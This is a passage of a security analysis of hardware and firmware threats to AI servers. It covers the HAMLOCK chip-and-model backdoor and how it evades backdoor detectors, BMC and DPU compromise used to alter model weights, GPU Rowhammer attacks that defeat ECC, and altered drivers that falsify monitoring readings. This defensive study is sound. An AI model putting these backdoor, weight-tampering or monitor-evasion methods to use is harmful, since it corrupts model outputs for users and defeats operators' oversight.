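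The theft therefore undermined a check that Windows performs on the host. A malicious driver that passes this check can do serious damage and could interfere with the GPU from outside. But the GPU's secure boot relies on different keys, and there is no public evidence that the thieves obtained those. Most AI servers also run Linux, which does not use these Windows certificates to decide which drivers to load. If an insider or someone who broke into the vendor's build system misused a key, that could be harder to notice than a theft, because the key would never leave the company.

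An attacker does not need a signing key to roll firmware back to an older version. If a vendor fixes a bug in version 6 of its firmware, version 5 still has a valid signature, so an attacker who can choose which version loads may be able to bring the bug back. Devices can prevent this by storing a minimum version number that software cannot lower. Gu and colleagues describe signature checks at each stage of Hopper's start-up but no version check, so it is unclear how far the GPU itself refuses old releases. An operator can also use attestation to check which version a GPU has loaded.

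Two hobbyist tools released in 2023, OMGVflash and NVflashk, similarly exploited the difference between a valid image and the right one. They bypassed restrictions on which video BIOS, the firmware that helps to initialise a graphics card, the installation program would write to which card. Owners of consumer cards used them to install the BIOS of a different model, often to raise the power limit. The tools did not reveal NVIDIA's signing keys, and nobody has shown that they let a Hopper or Blackwell data-centre GPU run unsigned code. They changed what an owner could write to a card's storage, whereas Hopper's boot processors check signatures when the GPU starts.

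### A backdoor divided between a model and a chip

Secure boot also depends on the chip itself being sound. A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit that someone adds while designing or manufacturing a chip. Firmware signatures do not cover it, and the owner cannot remove it with an update.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) combines hidden circuits in the chip with a small change to an image classifier. The altered model produces a signal when the image contains a trigger, in this case a square of 3 × 3 pixels, but on its own it still classifies the image correctly. One circuit added to the chip detects the signal, and another then causes the wrong answer by raising the score of the attacker's chosen category above the others.

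The simplest version alters one neuron, a unit in the model that computes

a = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the image, w is the neuron's list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that never falls as its input rises. Amgain and colleagues set the weights to zero outside the small patch where the trigger appears. They matched the signs of the remaining weights to the trigger's pixel values, which makes w · x large when the trigger is present. They chose b so that ordinary images stay below a threshold. The circuit needs to read only the result's sign bit or its 8-bit exponent. A second version uses three neurons in different layers and acts only when all three exceed their thresholds, which makes the signal harder to find by inspecting single neurons.

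On the malicious hardware, the one-neuron version worked on every image with the trigger, across four datasets and three types of model. The three-neuron version worked on 93% to 100%. Without the hardware, the altered models put at most 0.6% of these images in the attacker's category. Their accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to 2.8 percentage points, which a buyer might not notice without the original model to compare against.

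The team then tried tools that look for backdoors. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which examine a whole model, detected none of the altered models. They also missed DFBA, an ordinary backdoor that the team used for comparison, so this result is little evidence that moving part of the attack into hardware makes it harder to detect. Two other tools, IBD-PSC and TED, look for suspicious inputs by examining how the model processes them. They identified DFBA's trigger images well but did no better than chance on HAMLOCK's.

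These tests used the altered model without the malicious chip, so they show that someone who checks only the model file could approve it. They do not show that the same tools would fail if they could examine the model while it ran on the chip. Two simpler tools, STRIP and BBCal, performed close to chance on the complete system, but they did little better on DFBA. After the altered model was retrained or trimmed, the one-neuron version of the backdoor still worked every time, and the three-neuron version worked at least 89.5% of the time.

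The claim that nobody could detect the circuits has less support. Amgain and colleagues estimated the circuits' size and power use with chip-design software, and did not report making a physical chip. By their estimates, the circuits added at most 0.1% to the chip's area. They added less than 0.05% to power use in two of the three designs, but up to 3.4% in the third, a compact chip for the VGG-16 model. The researchers argue that normal variation between chips would hide such differences, but they did not test this on hardware.

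The attacker also needs unusual control over the victim's supply chain, because they have to alter the weights and build the chip, or at least control the software that prepares the model for it. Amgain and colleagues imagine a customer who sends a model to an outside manufacturer for use in a car or a small device such as a sensor. The manufacturer can change the weights before returning the product, and the customer may have no practical way to read them back. On a chip built for one model, each neuron has a fixed place, so the manufacturer knows where to put the circuits.

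The paper excludes commercial GPUs. The attack would be harder there because a GPU runs many different models and its software determines where each calculation takes place. A circuit that monitors one neuron's value would have to find it among a huge number of unrelated calculations. An attacker who controlled both the GPU's design and its compiler might be able to arrange this, but the experiments do not test it.

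The attack is also untested on language models. Swarup Bhunia, one of the paper's authors, said in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) that he expected the trigger mechanism to work for language models on custom accelerators, and that his team was developing such attacks. An attack on a language model would need a different final step, because forcing one category is not enough to control a long answer. Bhunia recommended inspecting finished chips for added circuits and monitoring a model's internal behaviour while it runs.

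## Management controllers and network processors that can reach server memory

Researchers have taken control of two smaller computers inside GPU servers, the baseboard management controller (BMC) and the data processing unit (DPU). In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium reported that it had used this kind of access to change a model's weights in memory, after which the model began to give dangerous advice. The attack works only if certain protections are off, and some operators have reasons to turn them off. Nobody has publicly run malicious firmware on a current data-centre GPU itself.

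### What a BMC can do, and why it outlasts a reinstall

Moore (2026), who heads the security company runZero, explained in *Lights Out* that a single login to a BMC is enough to switch the host on or off and choose the disk image it starts from. Administrators need these functions to repair servers remotely, but an intruder can use them to start the host with their own software.

Some BMCs can also reach the host's memory directly. On HPE's older iLO 4 controller, researchers could read and write host memory through a 16-megabyte window without the host's operating system detecting it. In 2019 they used this to recover encryption keys from a server that the NotPetya malware had locked. An intruder who controls how the host starts can usually take it over, and so reach the weights without such a window.

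The BMC keeps its firmware, settings and accounts on a flash chip separate from the host's disk, so they survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. Updating the BMC's firmware should remove a malicious copy, but the BMC often installs the update itself and reports which version it is running. iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in iLO 4 controllers in 2021, faked firmware updates and remained on the chip. To be sure of removing such malware, an operator has to rewrite the chip through a route the BMC does not control, or replace the board.

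Signature checks are meant to stop an intruder from installing altered BMC firmware. They have failed on some Supermicro servers, where the security company Binarly found two vulnerabilities that let attackers install malicious firmware and keep it there, according to SpaceDaily's *Binarly Unveils Broken Trust Research*.

An intruder can also move from the host to the BMC. On servers that use OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware, Moore found that a program with full control of the host could create a BMC administrator account without needing a password, because the internal channel between the two treats the host as trusted. A brief break-in on the host can therefore give an intruder lasting access. This is a particular problem for companies that rent out whole servers, because each customer has full control of the host and could keep access after the server passes to the next customer.

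### How attackers get into a BMC

NVIDIA's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in the AMI firmware and built nine working exploits. One exploit ran code on the BMC before any login, because the firmware copied incoming data into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length. The firmware also lacked several standard protections that would have made this attack harder.

NVIDIA's team used the BMC's remote screen and keyboard to change the host's start-up options and get into its operating system without a password. Secure boot was off on that host, but the team found that the BMC could write directly to the chip holding the host's start-up settings, and confirmed that an attacker could turn secure boot off this way. On a server like this one, the host's secure boot therefore gives little protection against a compromised BMC.

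Attackers have used at least one BMC vulnerability outside the laboratory. CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, lets an attacker bypass the login by falsifying one field of a web request, and it has the maximum severity score of 10. On 25 June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The listing is good evidence of real break-ins, but it does not link them to AI servers or altered models.

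Moore presented a much larger set of findings in August 2026. Over a month, runZero used several language models to take apart 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and look for flaws. The company counted 123 confirmed findings and drafted 35 security advisories for eight vendors. It tested some of the flaws on nine physical servers and others in emulators. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists eight affected product families, including those of Dell, HPE, Supermicro and AMI, but omits the details while vendors prepare fixes. Readers can therefore tell little from the total about how many of the flaws would let an outsider take over a server.

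To use most of these flaws, an attacker first has to reach the BMC over a network. Operators are supposed to keep BMCs on a separate management network, but many do not. The security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs reachable from the public internet, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). Two-thirds of them sent a value derived from the password to anyone who asked, without requiring a login. An attacker can test guesses against this value on their own computers, so the BMC records no failed logins. Researchers published the weakness in 2013, but vendors can't patch it without departing from the management protocol's specification.

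Long random passwords would still protect these machines, but Supermicro, whose servers are common in GPU data centres, gives each new BMC a password of exactly ten capital letters. Eight GPUs could try all of the about 141 trillion combinations in roughly an hour. Lava tested two BMCs at an American company that rents out GPU servers, with permission under the company's published policy, and recovered both passwords. The researchers stopped there, and the company closed the exposure. At least one GPU provider had therefore left its BMCs open, but this does not show that the leading AI developers do the same.

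Network separation can also fail without anyone noticing. On some boards the BMC shares the host's network port instead of using its own, so firewall rules written for the server also apply to the BMC. Moore notes that a command to the BMC can switch a server between shared and dedicated ports.

### The BlueField-3 bootkit

A DPU gives an intruder more direct access than most BMCs do, because it carries the host's network traffic and can use DMA. Like a BMC, it has its own storage, which reinstalling the host does not change.

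NVIDIA's BlueField cards check their software in stages as they start. According to NVIDIA, permanent code in the chip compares a public key with a hash stored in fuses, which nobody can rewrite, and each stage then verifies the next. One of the later stages is UEFI, the firmware that starts the card's operating system. NVIDIA's *UEFI Secure Boot* explains that UEFI checks the signatures on the boot loader and important operating-system files if the operator has enabled and configured this check.

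At the CanSecWest security conference in 2026, Lyakhov and Michael's *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit* demonstrated a way around this later check, UEFI Secure Boot, on the BlueField-3. Lyakhov and Michael used it to build the first known DPU bootkit, which is malware that runs before the operating system and can control what loads after it. They then used the card to launch a DMA attack on the host.

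The bypass does not imply that anyone can forge NVIDIA's signatures or change the key hash in the fuses. An attacker with a bootkit has little need to do either, because the software that loads after UEFI already controls the card's network switch and its access to the host. Lyakhov and Michael's summary of the talk omits what access an attacker would need beforehand and how the host's IOMMU was set, so it is hard to judge how many servers the attack would work on.

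An ordinary cloud customer may be able to break into the card. In July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-65094, a flaw in the BlueField-3 software that provides virtual network devices. Cyber Security News reported that the attack scenario involves a user of a virtual machine, and that the flaw lets an attacker write data to the wrong places in memory and possibly run their own code. The flaw has a severity score of 9 out of 10. Operators who rent out virtual machines on these servers therefore have to treat the card as something customers can attack, as well as part of their own network.

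### Eclypsium's changes to a model's weights

Eclypsium, where Lyakhov works, published its report on AI servers on 29 October 2026. According to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), NVIDIA took part in the demonstration.

The researchers altered the weights of a model on an NVIDIA platform. They reported that the altered model gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan and, in another test, told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

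For this attack, the intruder generally needs to be on a network that can reach the server's DPU or BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. The intruder can then use the DPU to read and change code and data in the server's memory. The researchers told CNN that the attack takes less than a minute and that the model's user notices nothing.

That minute presumably excludes the time an attacker needs to get onto the DPU and work out which weights to change. The second step took days in the PrisonBreak study. The attacker could then apply the same changes to any server that runs the same model and has the same weakness, provided they can find the weights in its memory.

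CNN did not name the model or report how many weights the researchers changed. It also did not say whether the weights were in main memory or GPU memory, which determines which protections could have blocked the attack. CNN did not report how well the altered model answered other questions, so the two wrong answers could have come from a precise change that left everything else intact or from damage that users would soon notice. The few-bit studies show that precise changes are possible, but CNN's account alone does not establish that Eclypsium made one.

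Eclypsium also gave examples of changes an attacker could try that would be harder to spot than bad medical advice. According to the report, as quoted in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026), a model that writes software could start to weaken the checks that confirm a program is connected to the right server, or choose an unsafe software component. A developer might accept such code because it works. Geller also notes that the easiest target is the host, with its operating system and graphics drivers, so an attacker who can already get in there may have no reason to attack the DPU.

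NVIDIA's spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry did not already know about, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that how well such protections work depends on how operators configure and use them. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Eclypsium offers firmware monitoring products and NVIDIA makes the hardware, but their statements do not contradict each other.

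CNN asked two outside specialists to review the findings, and both considered them credible. Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, called them a fairly general way into modern infrastructure and agreed that solutions have to start deeper in the system. FitzPatrick's comparison supports NVIDIA's point that the method is old. It also makes the findings easier to believe, because attackers have used DMA against ordinary computers for years, and a model's weights are data in memory like any other.

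### How an IOMMU blocks a device

If FitzPatrick is right, the main defence against this attack is the IOMMU. Suppose a DPU's driver on the host wants the card to deliver a network packet. A correctly configured IOMMU handles the transfer as follows:

1. The driver sets aside a page of main memory, typically 4,096 bytes, and asks the operating system to let the card use it.
2. The operating system adds an entry to the card's own table in the IOMMU. The entry links an address that the card may use to the physical page, and specifies whether the card may read the page, write to it, or both.
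3. The card sends a write request with that address. The request also carries the card's identity.
4. The IOMMU looks up the address in that card's table. If it finds an entry that allows writing, it replaces the address with the physical one and lets the request through.
5. If there is no such entry, the IOMMU blocks the request and reports a fault.
6. When the transfer is complete, the operating system removes the entry.

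Suppose an intruder controls the card, and the model's weights are elsewhere in main memory. The intruder can request any address, but the IOMMU looks up each one in the card's table, and no entry leads to the weights. The intruder can't add such an entry because the card has no permission to change the memory that holds the table.

An operator can weaken this protection in several ways, mostly to gain speed. The table includes some that involve PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processors and its cards.

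| Configuration | Why an operator might have it | What a compromised card could reach |
|---|---|---|
| IOMMU off | GPUDirect RDMA requires this or pass-through | All of main memory |
| IOMMU in pass-through mode | Faster transfers; GPUDirect RDMA | All of main memory |
| Devices behind the same PCIe switch may communicate directly | Faster transfers between network cards and GPUs | GPU memory that the GPU makes available to other devices, with no IOMMU check |
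| The card may store translated addresses and use them itself | Fewer lookups | Potentially any physical address, if the IOMMU trusts the card's translations |
| The operating system removes old entries in batches | Less work for each transfer | Pages from recent transfers, for a short time |
| The IOMMU starts only with the operating system | Older or badly configured start-up firmware | Main memory while the server is starting |

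Pass-through mode usually applies to devices that the host manages. If the host assigns a card to a virtual machine, the IOMMU can still confine the card to that virtual machine's memory. This protects other customers on the server, but not a model running in that virtual machine.

Direct traffic between devices matters for AI servers because the weights normally sit in GPU memory. Even if a strict IOMMU guards main memory, the network card could still write to GPU memory through a PCIe switch, bypassing the IOMMU. PCIe switches have a setting that sends this traffic through the IOMMU, but it slows the transfers that GPUDirect RDMA is meant to speed up.

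Even with a strict IOMMU, a compromised DPU can still access the data it is supposed to handle. Many clusters load models from storage over the network, so the weights may pass through the DPU. The DPU could change them in transit without altering the stored file. Encrypting the transfer between storage and host, with a check that detects changes, would prevent this, as would checking the file's hash on the host after it arrives. The same kind of encryption protects prompts and replies, as long as it ends on the host rather than the DPU.

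The IOMMU also can't protect memory from an intruder who controls the software that configures it. An intruder could gain that control by using a BMC's remote keyboard to take over the host, then turn the IOMMU off or add entries to its tables. The BMC wouldn't need to use DMA. Other attacks leave the IOMMU on and exploit the software that handles a device's data, as GPUBreach did with errors in the GPU's driver. A confidential virtual machine adds a separate barrier, because the CPU encrypts its memory and the host cannot simply grant a device access to it.

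### Using a DPU as a security monitor

NVIDIA also markets DPUs as protection for the servers they are attached to. It says that monitoring on a BlueField card continues even if the host is compromised, and that attackers cannot tamper with the policies the card enforces. *NVIDIA Brings Cybersecurity to Every AI Factory* (Ozery) describes one such product, DOCA Argus, as running on every server to detect attacks on AI workloads.

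A newer product, Sentry, runs on BlueField-4 cards. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, it monitors communication between AI agents, language models and outside services, and can cut off an agent within milliseconds if the agent breaks the operator's rules. NVIDIA published a technical description of Sentry on 21 October 2026, eight days before Eclypsium's report appeared.

NVIDIA's argument is sound for malware on the host, and without such a monitor an operator may never learn that an intruder has taken over the host. But the argument holds only if the card itself is sound, and the BlueField-3 bootkit shows that the card can be compromised. An intruder on the card could use the card's access to attack the host while making the monitor report that nothing was wrong.

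The risk depends partly on how much access the monitor needs. A tool that only inspects network traffic doesn't need access to the host's memory. NVIDIA's App Shield needs to read a program's memory to check it, but not to change it. An IOMMU can let a device read a page without letting it write there, so in principle an operator could give the card read-only access. A compromised card could then steal the weights but not alter them in main memory. If the IOMMU is off or in pass-through mode, a card that can read the weights can also overwrite them.

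## Flipping bits in GPU memory from an ordinary program

Rowhammer lets a customer who only runs programs on a shared GPU change other users' data by disturbing the memory chips. The customer doesn't need the direct path to the server's memory that an intruder gets by controlling a network card. In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto used Rowhammer to flip eight bits on a workstation card. By August 2026 the same group could take over the host computer from an ordinary GPU program, even with the card's error correction on. All the published flips are on cards with GDDR6, a type of memory common in workstation and gaming cards. Nobody has publicly shown the attack on the GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that run most large models.

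### Why reading one row can change another

DRAM, the kind of memory chip that both CPUs and GPUs use, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells form rows of one or two kilobytes, and thousands of rows form a bank. To read any part of a row, the chip has to activate the whole row and copy it into a buffer. The charge leaks, so the memory controller refreshes each row every few tens of milliseconds.

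Each activation also slightly disturbs the cells in nearby rows. If a program activates one row thousands of times before the next refresh, a weak cell nearby can leak enough charge to flip its bit. The program reads only its own data, so the page tables allow every access.

An attacker can't choose which bits flip, because that depends on small manufacturing differences between memory cells. But a weak cell tends to flip again under the same treatment, so the attacker can first look for weak cells in their own memory, then target them once they hold a victim's data.

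Researchers have attacked CPU memory this way for over a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to do it on a separate graphics card, and it gives several reasons why GPUs were harder. An attacker has to know which addresses are in neighbouring rows, but NVIDIA does not publish the layout and hides physical addresses even from privileged software. Reading from memory takes about 300 nanoseconds on a GPU, roughly four times as long as on a CPU. GDDR6 also refreshes its rows more often, so fewer activations fit between two refreshes. The chips also have an undocumented defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Researchers can study such defences in CPU memory on special test boards, but no open equivalent existed for GDDR6.

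The team inferred the memory layout from small differences in access time. To make up for the slow memory, they ran many threads in parallel, which gave about five times as many row activations as a single thread. The built-in defence tracked only a limited number of rows, so an attacker could overload it.

### Eight flips on one card

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar tested an RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, with ECC turned off. They hammered four banks and found eight bits that would flip, at least one in each bank. The most sensitive bit needed about 12,300 activations to flip.

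They then attacked five image classifiers with FP16 weights. The attacker and the victim took turns on the GPU, as customers do on some cloud services. The team made 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour. Each attempt hit a different weight, and the team did not aim at a particular one.

The results depended on which bit of the weight the weak cell held. Two of the four cells tested held the top exponent bit, and the worst flips there cut accuracy from 57–80% to 0.12% or less. The other two held fraction bits, and flipping those changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. PrisonBreak showed with language models that chosen flips on the same type of card can do subtler harm.

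In July 2025 NVIDIA urged its customers to enable system-level ECC, according to The Hacker News (2025). ECC protects against a few scattered flips because it corrects any single one, but on the A6000 it slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and took up about 6% of the memory. While working on their next attack, GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out workstation cards with ECC off by default.

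### From one flip to the whole memory

In April 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported that separate teams had developed three new attacks, called GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach. All three used bit flips to take over the GPU's page tables.

Each page-table entry holds the number of the physical page behind one of a program's addresses. The tables are in GPU memory, in the same chips as everyone's data, so Rowhammer can flip bits in them too. An attack on them works as follows:

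1. The attacker flips a bit of the page number in one of their own entries.
2. The entry now leads to a page that holds another part of the attacker's page table.
3. The attacker's program writes to that address as it would to any other, and so rewrites its own entries.
4. The program can now enter the number of any physical page, including pages that belong to other users.

The GPU still checks every access, but against a table that the attacker wrote. The attacker can then set any byte in the GPU's memory to any value without flipping more bits.

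To test this access, Lin and colleagues ran GPUBreach against another program that was exchanging cryptographic keys on the same GPU. The secret key was in memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds at a time, and they recovered it in 44 of 1,000 exchanges. Model weights are an easier target because they stay in memory for as long as the serving program runs.

A page-table entry can also point to the host's main memory, which the GPU reaches by DMA. GDDRHammer and GeForge used this to take over the host, but only with the IOMMU off. In *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, Schneier quotes a statement that the IOMMU is off by default in the BIOS. GPUBreach also worked with the IOMMU on.

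The flip rates in the table come from *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which collected them from the earlier papers. All four attacks required ECC to be off.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 | IOMMU | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Makes no difference | Damage to another user's model |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Off | Control of GPU memory and the host |
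| GeForge | 18 | Off | Control of GPU memory and the host |
| GPUBreach | 45 | On | Control of GPU memory and the host |

The A6000 is not unusually vulnerable. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues also attacked the RTX 3060, a gaming card. They flipped 1,171 bits on it, against 202 on the A6000, according to Tom's Hardware. The same article reports that most of the 25 GDDR6 GPUs tested were vulnerable. Cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory showed no flips.

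### Changing one branch in cuBLAS

An attacker with control of GPU memory can also alter the code that runs a model, as Lin and colleagues did with the cuBLAS library. The copy in GPU memory contained 5,436 branch instructions, where a program takes one of two paths. Most of these don't matter much, and 1,000 attempts at changing branches at random over 24 hours found none that ruined every model. The team then narrowed the search by elimination on their own copy of the library, using one image classifier, AlexNet, and found an effective branch in under two hours.

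Disabling that one branch cut the accuracy of AlexNet and four other classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The programs did not crash, and they still returned valid categories. Their running time changed by less than 7%, so a monitor that tracked only crashes and speed would probably have missed the attack.

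Checking the weights would also have missed the change, because every weight was still correct. So would hashing the cuBLAS file on disk, because only the copy in GPU memory had changed, and ordinary users cannot read that copy.

Lin and colleagues call the attack stealthy, and its cause is hard to detect. Its effect is easier to detect, because any operator who tested the model on a few images with known answers would notice that its answers were no better than guesses.

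The experiment also does not show whether changing library code could steer a language model towards particular answers. Many layers use the same matrix routine, whatever the topic, so changing it is less precise than editing the weights.

### How GPUBreach reached the host

Even a strict IOMMU lets the GPU reach the part of main memory where the driver receives messages from the GSP and from the GPU's memory management unit. The driver assumes that only these two trusted components write there, but a program that controls the GPU's page tables can also write there.

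One message specified how much data the driver should copy into a buffer, and the driver did not check that the data would fit. By falsifying this amount, Lin and colleagues made the driver overwrite its own data next to the buffer, which they used to gain administrator rights on the host. The IOMMU did not block the attack because the GPU wrote only to memory it was allowed to use, and the driver itself overwrote the data next to the buffer.

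The attack assumes the attacker already knows where certain data is in the host's memory, which other techniques can reveal. It worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. The team also found dozens of other places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them.

This half of the attack does not depend on Rowhammer. The team repeated it on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4, a data-centre card, by simulating the bit flips, because neither card showed real ones. Any other way of gaining the same control over a GPU's memory could therefore be used to attack the host. NVIDIA could close this route in software by making the driver check everything it receives from the GPU, even if the memory chips stayed vulnerable.

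### What ECC can repair

The ECC on these cards is a single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting code. A very small code of this type stores each bit four times, so that the only valid patterns are 0000 and 1111. Suppose the memory holds 0000:

- After one flip it holds 0001. The nearest valid pattern is 0000, so the code restores it correctly.
- After two flips it holds 0011, which is equally far from both valid patterns. The code detects an error but cannot tell which pattern was right.
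- After three flips it holds 0111. The nearest valid pattern is now 1111, so the code "corrects" the fourth bit as well and reports a successful repair.

Real codes use far less extra memory, but three flips can still look like one flip in a different piece of data. NVIDIA does not publish its design, but Lin and colleagues inferred from the errors they could provoke that one byte of check bits protects each block of 16 bytes. An attacker therefore needs at least two flips in the same block to cause damage that ECC can't correct, and at least three for the damage to go undetected.

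Earlier attacks produced too few flips for this. GPUThor hammers the rows next to its target 6.6 times as hard as GPUHammer did and still evades the chips' built-in defence. Lin and colleagues tried both methods on four workstation cards, spending a day on each of four banks per card. They had ECC off for these counts:

| Card | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Double flips in 16 bytes | Triple flips in 16 bytes |
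|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

There were 387 double flips and two triple flips in total. With ECC off, the higher rate also sped up the page-table attack. On the A6000, the time from start to full control fell from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

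The A5000's figures show why so many flips matter. The following is the author's own calculation. The four banks tested hold a quarter of a gigabyte, or N = 16,777,216 blocks of 16 bytes. At 377,552 flips per gigabyte, they contain about 94,388 flips, so the average number per block is

λ = 94,388 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.0056

If each flip lands independently of the others, the expected numbers of blocks with two and three flips are approximately

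double: N × λ² / 2 ≈ 265

triple: N × λ³ / 6 ≈ 0.5

Lin and colleagues found 306 double flips and 2 triple flips. Chance alone therefore accounts for most of the double flips. Differences between the banks explain part of the excess, because a bank with more flips than average has disproportionately many double flips. The 2 triple flips could easily be luck, even though only 0.5 were expected.

The formula for double flips contains λ², so an attack that causes ten times as many flips causes about a hundred times as many doubles. It also causes about a thousand times as many triples. At GDDRHammer's 758 flips per gigabyte, the same quarter gigabyte would contain only about 0.001 double flips, so ECC was an effective defence in the spring of 2026. It stopped being one because the flip rate rose, without any new weakness in the error-correcting code.

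### Ten milliseconds too late

Lin and colleagues could turn on ECC only for the A6000, which was in their own laboratory. The other three cards were in a cloud whose provider did not offer the setting. With ECC on, four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple bit flip that it wrongly corrected.

After an uncorrectable error, the driver stops every program on the card, and nobody can use the GPU until it is reset. The team estimates that an attacker causing about one such error an hour could keep the card out of service 23% of the time, given that a cloud server takes some 20 minutes to restart. The card marked itself as defective within 18 hours, after the ninth error in one bank.

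However, the driver takes about 10 milliseconds to act after the GPU detects the error, and until then programs keep running and can use the corrupted data. If that data is a page-table entry, the attacker can use the false entry during that time. With the IOMMU off, the team needed less than one millisecond to give their program administrator rights on the host, and the program kept those rights after the GPU stopped. Of the 94 errors, 26 were suitable for this attack.

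The longer route through the driver's errors is hard to complete in 10 milliseconds. But the team had no such time limit with the wrongly corrected triple flip, because the GPU treated it as a successful repair and let the program continue. They used it to take over the host with both ECC and the IOMMU turned on.

A detected double flip on the GPU does little to help an attacker change a model's answers, because the reset also ends the serving program, which then has to reload clean weights. The attacker's lasting gain is control of the host, which lets them alter the weights after the restart.

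These results are strong evidence that ECC is not a sufficient defence, but the attack is still difficult with ECC on. Finding suitable cells without triggering an uncorrectable error took about four days, and the attack itself then took under two minutes. Weak cells differ from card to card, so the attacker would have to do this search on the same card that they later attack. The team also assumed that nobody else was using the GPU. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported that, with ECC on, the attack takes over the host from all four cards, but the paper demonstrates this only for the A6000.

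### Which GPUs are at risk

As of December 2026, there is no known public demonstration of Rowhammer flips on a data-centre GPU with HBM. GPUHammer found none on an A100, and GPUThor found none on an A30. GPUThor also found none on several GDDR6 cards, including the L4, L40 and A10 data-centre cards. NVIDIA reported no flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested with the same patterns, according to CyberInsider (2026).

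This does not show that HBM is immune. The researchers had developed their methods on GDDR6 cards, and getting past a different built-in defence may take a different approach. Other researchers, using special test boards, have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, not far above the 12,300 that the A6000 needed. Newer types of HBM also correct single flips inside the chip, which could hide a weakness from researchers.

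The Next Web relayed a report that GPUThor's takeover could still work on the A100. The paper argues only that a triple flip would get past the A100's ECC because it is of the same class. Nobody has yet shown any bit flip on an A100.

NVIDIA updated its advice on 21 August 2026, in a notice summarised by OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC on every card that supports it, but now advises operators to combine it with an IOMMU and check that the IOMMU is working. It also advises them to use data-centre products where they need more assurance, review who shares each GPU, and watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update alone does not fully fix the problem. The IOMMU advice is hard to follow for operators who use GPUDirect RDMA, which needs the IOMMU off or in pass-through mode.

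Not sharing a GPU between customers prevents the simplest attack, in which one customer changes another's data. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which divides a GPU into separate parts, also helps because it gives each user different memory channels. Lin and colleagues say it is unknown whether GPUBreach would work against a GPU divided in this way. A company that does not share its GPUs may still run code it does not trust, such as a downloaded software package or a program written by an AI agent.

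Monitoring could reveal an attack in progress, because a search for useful flips is likely to cause many single flips, which ECC corrects and counts. When ECC wrongly corrects a triple flip, it adds it to the same count as an ordinary correction. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising, so an operator has to watch how fast it rises from the start.

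## Operating systems, drivers and CUDA libraries

GPUThor can give an ordinary GPU program administrator rights on the host. With those rights, an attacker can replace the GPU driver or alter the operating system's kernel, and then change a model's weights, code or inputs without flipping any more bits. Some changes don't need administrator rights, because the serving program loads libraries and compilers that run with its privileges. Researchers have built altered compilers that leave every answer correct unless the input contains a secret pattern, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal them. They demonstrated this on image classifiers and small text classifiers, not on the large models that chatbots use.

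### What an altered kernel or driver controls

The kernel maps the addresses used by CPU programs to physical memory, and the kernel-mode driver does the same for GPU programs. An altered kernel could therefore give the serving program a changed page of library code while the library file on disk stays unchanged. An altered driver could give an intruder's program access to the memory that holds the weights.

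An altered driver can also intercept the commands that programs send to the GPU, as Yan, Karlin and Grant's driver did. An intruder who controls such a driver could change the weights as they load, replace a routine before it reaches the GPU, or alter the input token IDs and output probabilities.

Monitoring tools get most of their readings through the same driver. These readings include the GPU's memory use, the list of programs running on it and its count of memory errors. An operator who watches the error count for signs of Rowhammer would see whatever number an altered driver supplied.

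Checks run on a compromised host cannot reliably show that the host is intact. When an operator hashes the driver file, the hashing program reads the file through the kernel, and an altered kernel can supply the original file while the server runs a different one. Copying the weights back from the GPU for inspection has the same weakness, because the copy passes through software that the intruder controls. A wrong hash would still expose a careless intruder, but a correct hash is only weak evidence that the driver is unaltered. Better evidence has to come from outside the kernel's control, for example from a chip that recorded the kernel's hash before the kernel started, or from comparing outputs with a second machine.

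A confidential virtual machine protects the model from the host's kernel, but the model still depends on the virtual machine's own kernel. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine holds the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU, and has the privileges to configure the GPU. An intruder who takes over the virtual machine from inside can undermine the GPU's protection too.

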